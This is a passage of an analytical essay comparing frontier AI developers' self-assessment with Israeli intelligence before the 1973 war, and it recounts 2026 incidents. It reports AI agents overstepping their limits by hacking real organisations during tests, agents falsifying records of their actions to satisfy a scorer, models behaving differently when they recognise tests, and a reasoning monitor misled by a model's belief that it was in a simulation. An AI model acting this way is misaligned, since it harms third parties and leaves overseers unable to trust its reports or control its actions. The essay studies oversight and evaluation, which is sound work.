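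The researchers also got better evidence by asking for it. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what might be missing, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 mostly complete records from a broader search, including some they already had. They write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding.

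But OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and could redact anything not already public. The inquiry did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, or its handling of the incident. The outsiders could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice, the question most like the one the Agranat Commission faced.

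They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Even independent investigators who depend on a developer's tools may share some of the developer's blind spots.

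### The incidents Anthropic found afterwards

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

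The earliest of these break-ins had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. That seems fair, since Anthropic looked for them only after a competitor disclosed a similar failure.

In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for a METR investigation when they found a set that Anthropic's first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside review had led staff to the fourth break-in before METR published anything.

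Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had written that they took the real systems for part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Anthropic had tested the explanation by rerunning one model, Mythos 5, from various points in its attack and changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the attack to fresh copies of the model, without the reasoning that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. AMAN's analysts had a similar problem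 in October 1973. They already had an explanation for the Egyptian troops and fitted each new photograph into it.

Anthropic's second assessment is evidence for letting developers judge themselves, since the company published a conclusion less flattering than its first. But the first conclusion stood for over a month, and it relied on statements from the models under investigation.

### Evidence, trust and the word "low"

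The two cases are most alike in who controls the evidence. Casar had asked for the logs of the attacks. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attacks, and he replied that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" this without the logs. Anthropic later tested the claim and found that the misuse filters on one released model would have blocked the three main incidents. This is useful, but Anthropic again ran the tests itself.

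The gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons is perhaps the closest parallel to Zeira's listening devices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. In both cases people relied on an assessment that assumed some equipment was running when it was not. Zeira knew his devices were off, but Anthropic says it had overlooked the gap. Honest reporting would have corrected Elazar's mistake, but Anthropic's readers needed someone to inspect the filters, because the company did not know there was anything to report.

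Outside evaluators depend on developers for data, as the American agencies depended on Israel in 1973, but they get closer to the raw material. The Americans received many of Israel's conclusions ready-made, whereas the METR team read what the agents had written while working. However, evaluators also need developers to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admit that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

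It is harder to find a parallel to the trust that AMAN earned by being right in May 1973. There is little evidence that developers have gained officials' trust by releasing many models without a catastrophe. After the summer of 2026, officials were, if anything, less trusting. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

A clean record can also mislead in another way. Until late July, Anthropic would have said that its hacking tests had never harmed a real organisation, but four incidents had already occurred. The record looked clean partly because no one had checked. AMAN, by contrast, watched the canal in May 1973 and correctly saw that no attack came.

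The two cases are closely alike in their use of verbal ratings. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated AI research as "low", but according to ai.rud.is it does so with less conviction than before, because models have become too capable for its best tests. Zeira and Shalev also kept the same phrase while the evidence behind it changed. Anthropic publishes its reasoning at length, so a patient reader can see some of this change, whereas Meir usually heard only the conclusion.

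The word "low" is even less informative when the possible loss is enormous. If a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as taking the precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, and "low" could easily describe a probability above or below that.

### The developer pays for its own warning

AMAN only advised the people who made the decisions, whereas a frontier developer estimates the danger of its own model, decides whether to release it, and earns money from releasing it. Self-assessment by a developer is therefore more worrying than AMAN's monopoly in one respect, because a developer could estimate the risk perfectly and still take too much of it.

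Suppose that, as with the call-up in the earlier example, delaying a dangerous model would cost 1 unit and avert a loss of 50, so society's action threshold is again 2%. If the developer would bear only 10 of the 50, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the rest, its own threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. At a 5% risk, the developer would lose money on average by waiting, even though society as a whole would gain. Delay would also hurt the people who would have used the model. If their loss were another unit, society's threshold would rise to 4%, still well below the developer's.

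AMAN also had a stake in its own assessments. According to Small Wars Journal, analysts who have built careers on a conception and politicians who have endorsed it have reasons to preserve it. Zeira also thought intelligence should calm the country's nerves, though he did not have to pay for a call-up of the reserves.

One advantage of combining the two roles is that a developer can act on its own warning at once. Even if Zeira had changed his mind on 3 October, he would have had to convince Elazar, Dayan and Meir. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs without needing anyone else's approval.

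Another difference is that there are several developers, which helped in July 2026. OpenAI's announcement followed Hugging Face's and led Anthropic to search its files. In the following weeks, according to Axios, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests. No rival service could have embarrassed AMAN in this way in 1973.

But each developer assesses its own models. OpenAI cannot examine Anthropic's unreleased models, so the industry is closer to a group of small monopolies than to competing assessors. Both companies had also made the same mistake of trusting restrictions on internet access that did not work.

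### Tests that models recognise

Developers can change a model's situation and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this when it changed the evidence in front of Mythos 5. It also reran parts of an attack by an older model, Opus 4.7, with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Such experiments can distinguish between the kinds of explanation that historians of 1973 still argue about, because analysts could not rerun that October with fewer Egyptian bridges to see whether Sadat still attacked.

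However, outsiders can repeat a test only if they can use the model. METR's team had no access to the model that led the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

Repetition also doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but in only 0.1% of tasks it identifies as tests, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, of their runs. A million more runs would measure that 0.59% precisely, but the rate in real tasks would still be more than eight times as high.

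Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. The best model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

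In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as a test, which was dangerous because the test consisted of attacking things. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% might reflect recklessness or just accurate recognition of a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world, and says it had not found signs of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

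Egypt's deception was different because a government planned it to mislead Israel about a war. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide what it did. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did look for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages. As far as anyone can tell, the agents did this to satisfy the scorer, not as part of a larger plan. A developer that relies on such records could still be misled.

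A monitor can also be misled without any forged records. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. An assessor who relies only on the other side's account of its intentions has little protection if that account is wrong, whether or not anyone meant to deceive him.

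### When OpenAI warned about its own models

Developers do sometimes give unwelcome warnings. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. At the end of the month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

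AMAN gave no comparable warning before the morning of the war. OpenAI's decisions put it at a disadvantage in its race with competitors, so they are good evidence that a developer will not always find its own products safe. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger example, because the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra changed the terms of its release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing that model two days after the rating, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

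It is difficult to draw a general conclusion from these two decisions because OpenAI made them after Hugging Face had exposed its agents, while prosecutors and members of Congress were asking questions. Its staff may have become more careful because they had learned how dangerous the models were, or because outsiders were watching. Only the first reason could be expected to keep a developer careful after outsiders stopped watching.

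Warnings alone are also not enough to work out a success rate. The public hears when a developer holds back a model, but it may never hear about one the developer released and should have held back, unless something goes wrong.

### Which Israeli remedies would carry over?

Access to raw evidence has the best support. A fuller set of transcripts improved METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or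 at least review the company's investigation.

Collecting evidence separately from the developer would also help, since an outsider who sees only the developer's records will miss whatever it failed to record. The Mossad's agents gave Israel a source that AMAN did not control. Hugging Face's security logs provided similarly independent evidence in July 2026. So did a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet for the test, and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions there. But two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, so governments could not rely on victims alone.

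The former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposes that the government bring the scattered signals together in a weekly council of AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would write a classified assessment, with the evidence for and against each danger, for one White House official who could order further tests. It might have connected OpenAI's sightings in May with the break-ins at Anthropic. But it would still depend on what the companies chose to share, and if it became the only body to write an estimate, it would have a monopoly on assessment, as Israeli military intelligence did before the 1973 war.

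Protected dissent seems less directly relevant. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May was apparently held back less by fear than by having no route to the right people, and there is no public evidence that anyone silenced it. Casar asked Anthropic whether anybody there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, but he had received no answer by 2 September. A developer could set up a devil's advocate unit like AMAN's, but its staff would also have to criticise people who decide their promotions.

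The last remedy is for someone other than the assessor to set the threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the first Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems established how much risk society would accept. It also argues that AI companies and safety organisations have since taken over this choice for AI without democratic deliberation. On this view, METR should not set the threshold either. A legislature or regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers and evaluators could then estimate whether a model exceeds that level.

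This division would correct the mismatch between a developer's threshold and society's, as long as the regulator also decided in advance which test results would count as crossing the threshold.

### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

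They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system. For those plants, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors at random, so that a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually above it. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about violations.

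An outside assessor can therefore be of very little use if the company being assessed controls the assessor's income. METR takes no payment from developers but still depends on them for access. A levy on developers could finance a common fund for evaluations, and a public body could assign evaluators from an approved list.

There are three reasons for caution in applying the result to AI. First, the researchers introduced the changes mostly together, so the experiment cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. Second, false reports could be caught because anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's smoke again, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Third, a state can choose among many pollution auditors, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

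### What more assessors would cost

Adding assessors who can stop a release reduces missed dangers but usually produces more false alarms. Suppose each assessor misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The combined error rates then depend on how many assessors must object to stop a release.

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
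|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |

If any one of the three assessors can stop a release, almost no dangerous model gets through, but more than a quarter of safe models are held up. Requiring two objections makes both errors rarer than with a single assessor. These gains shrink when the assessors share assumptions or data, and the experience of AMAN and the Shin Bet suggests they often will.

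The best rule depends on how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do, and on how quickly a developer can respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models an analyst's decision to warn before Pearl Harbor, makes the timing of a warning depend on the risk of a false alert, the risk of a missed one, and the lead time the response requires. A developer can switch off a test within hours, so it can wait for fairly good evidence if its monitoring works, but it cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. False alarms also do lasting harm, since Israel's commanders questioned AMAN less after the needless call-up of May 1973.

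More assessors can also blur responsibility. Anthropic used Irregular partly to make its tests more varied and independent. Either company could have checked whether the test machines were connected to the internet, but neither found the open connection. Anthropic said afterwards that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A similar rule could apply to outside evaluation in general, so that a developer could not excuse a bad release by citing an evaluator's approval.

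Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. The transcripts of a successful attack may show others how to repeat it, and Anthropic at first withheld most of its own transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Developers should probably give a few vetted outsiders full access instead of publishing everything. In 1973, military intelligence could similarly have told Elazar and Meir that the listening devices were off without revealing the devices' location to the Egyptians.

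### One case, chosen because it failed

The Yom Kippur War is a famous example of an assessment monopoly because AMAN's estimate was disastrously wrong, and few people would have studied its mandate if it had been right. To measure how much a monopoly raises the risk of failure, one would need to compare many countries that have one assessor with many that have several, including the quiet years when their estimates were correct. AMAN's own forecasts of no war in December 1972 and May 1973 were correct.

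The record of AI incidents has a similar bias. They became public because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI traced it, and Anthropic then decided to search its old transcripts. A developer that never searched its own would have had nothing to disclose, and would have looked safer than OpenAI or Anthropic.
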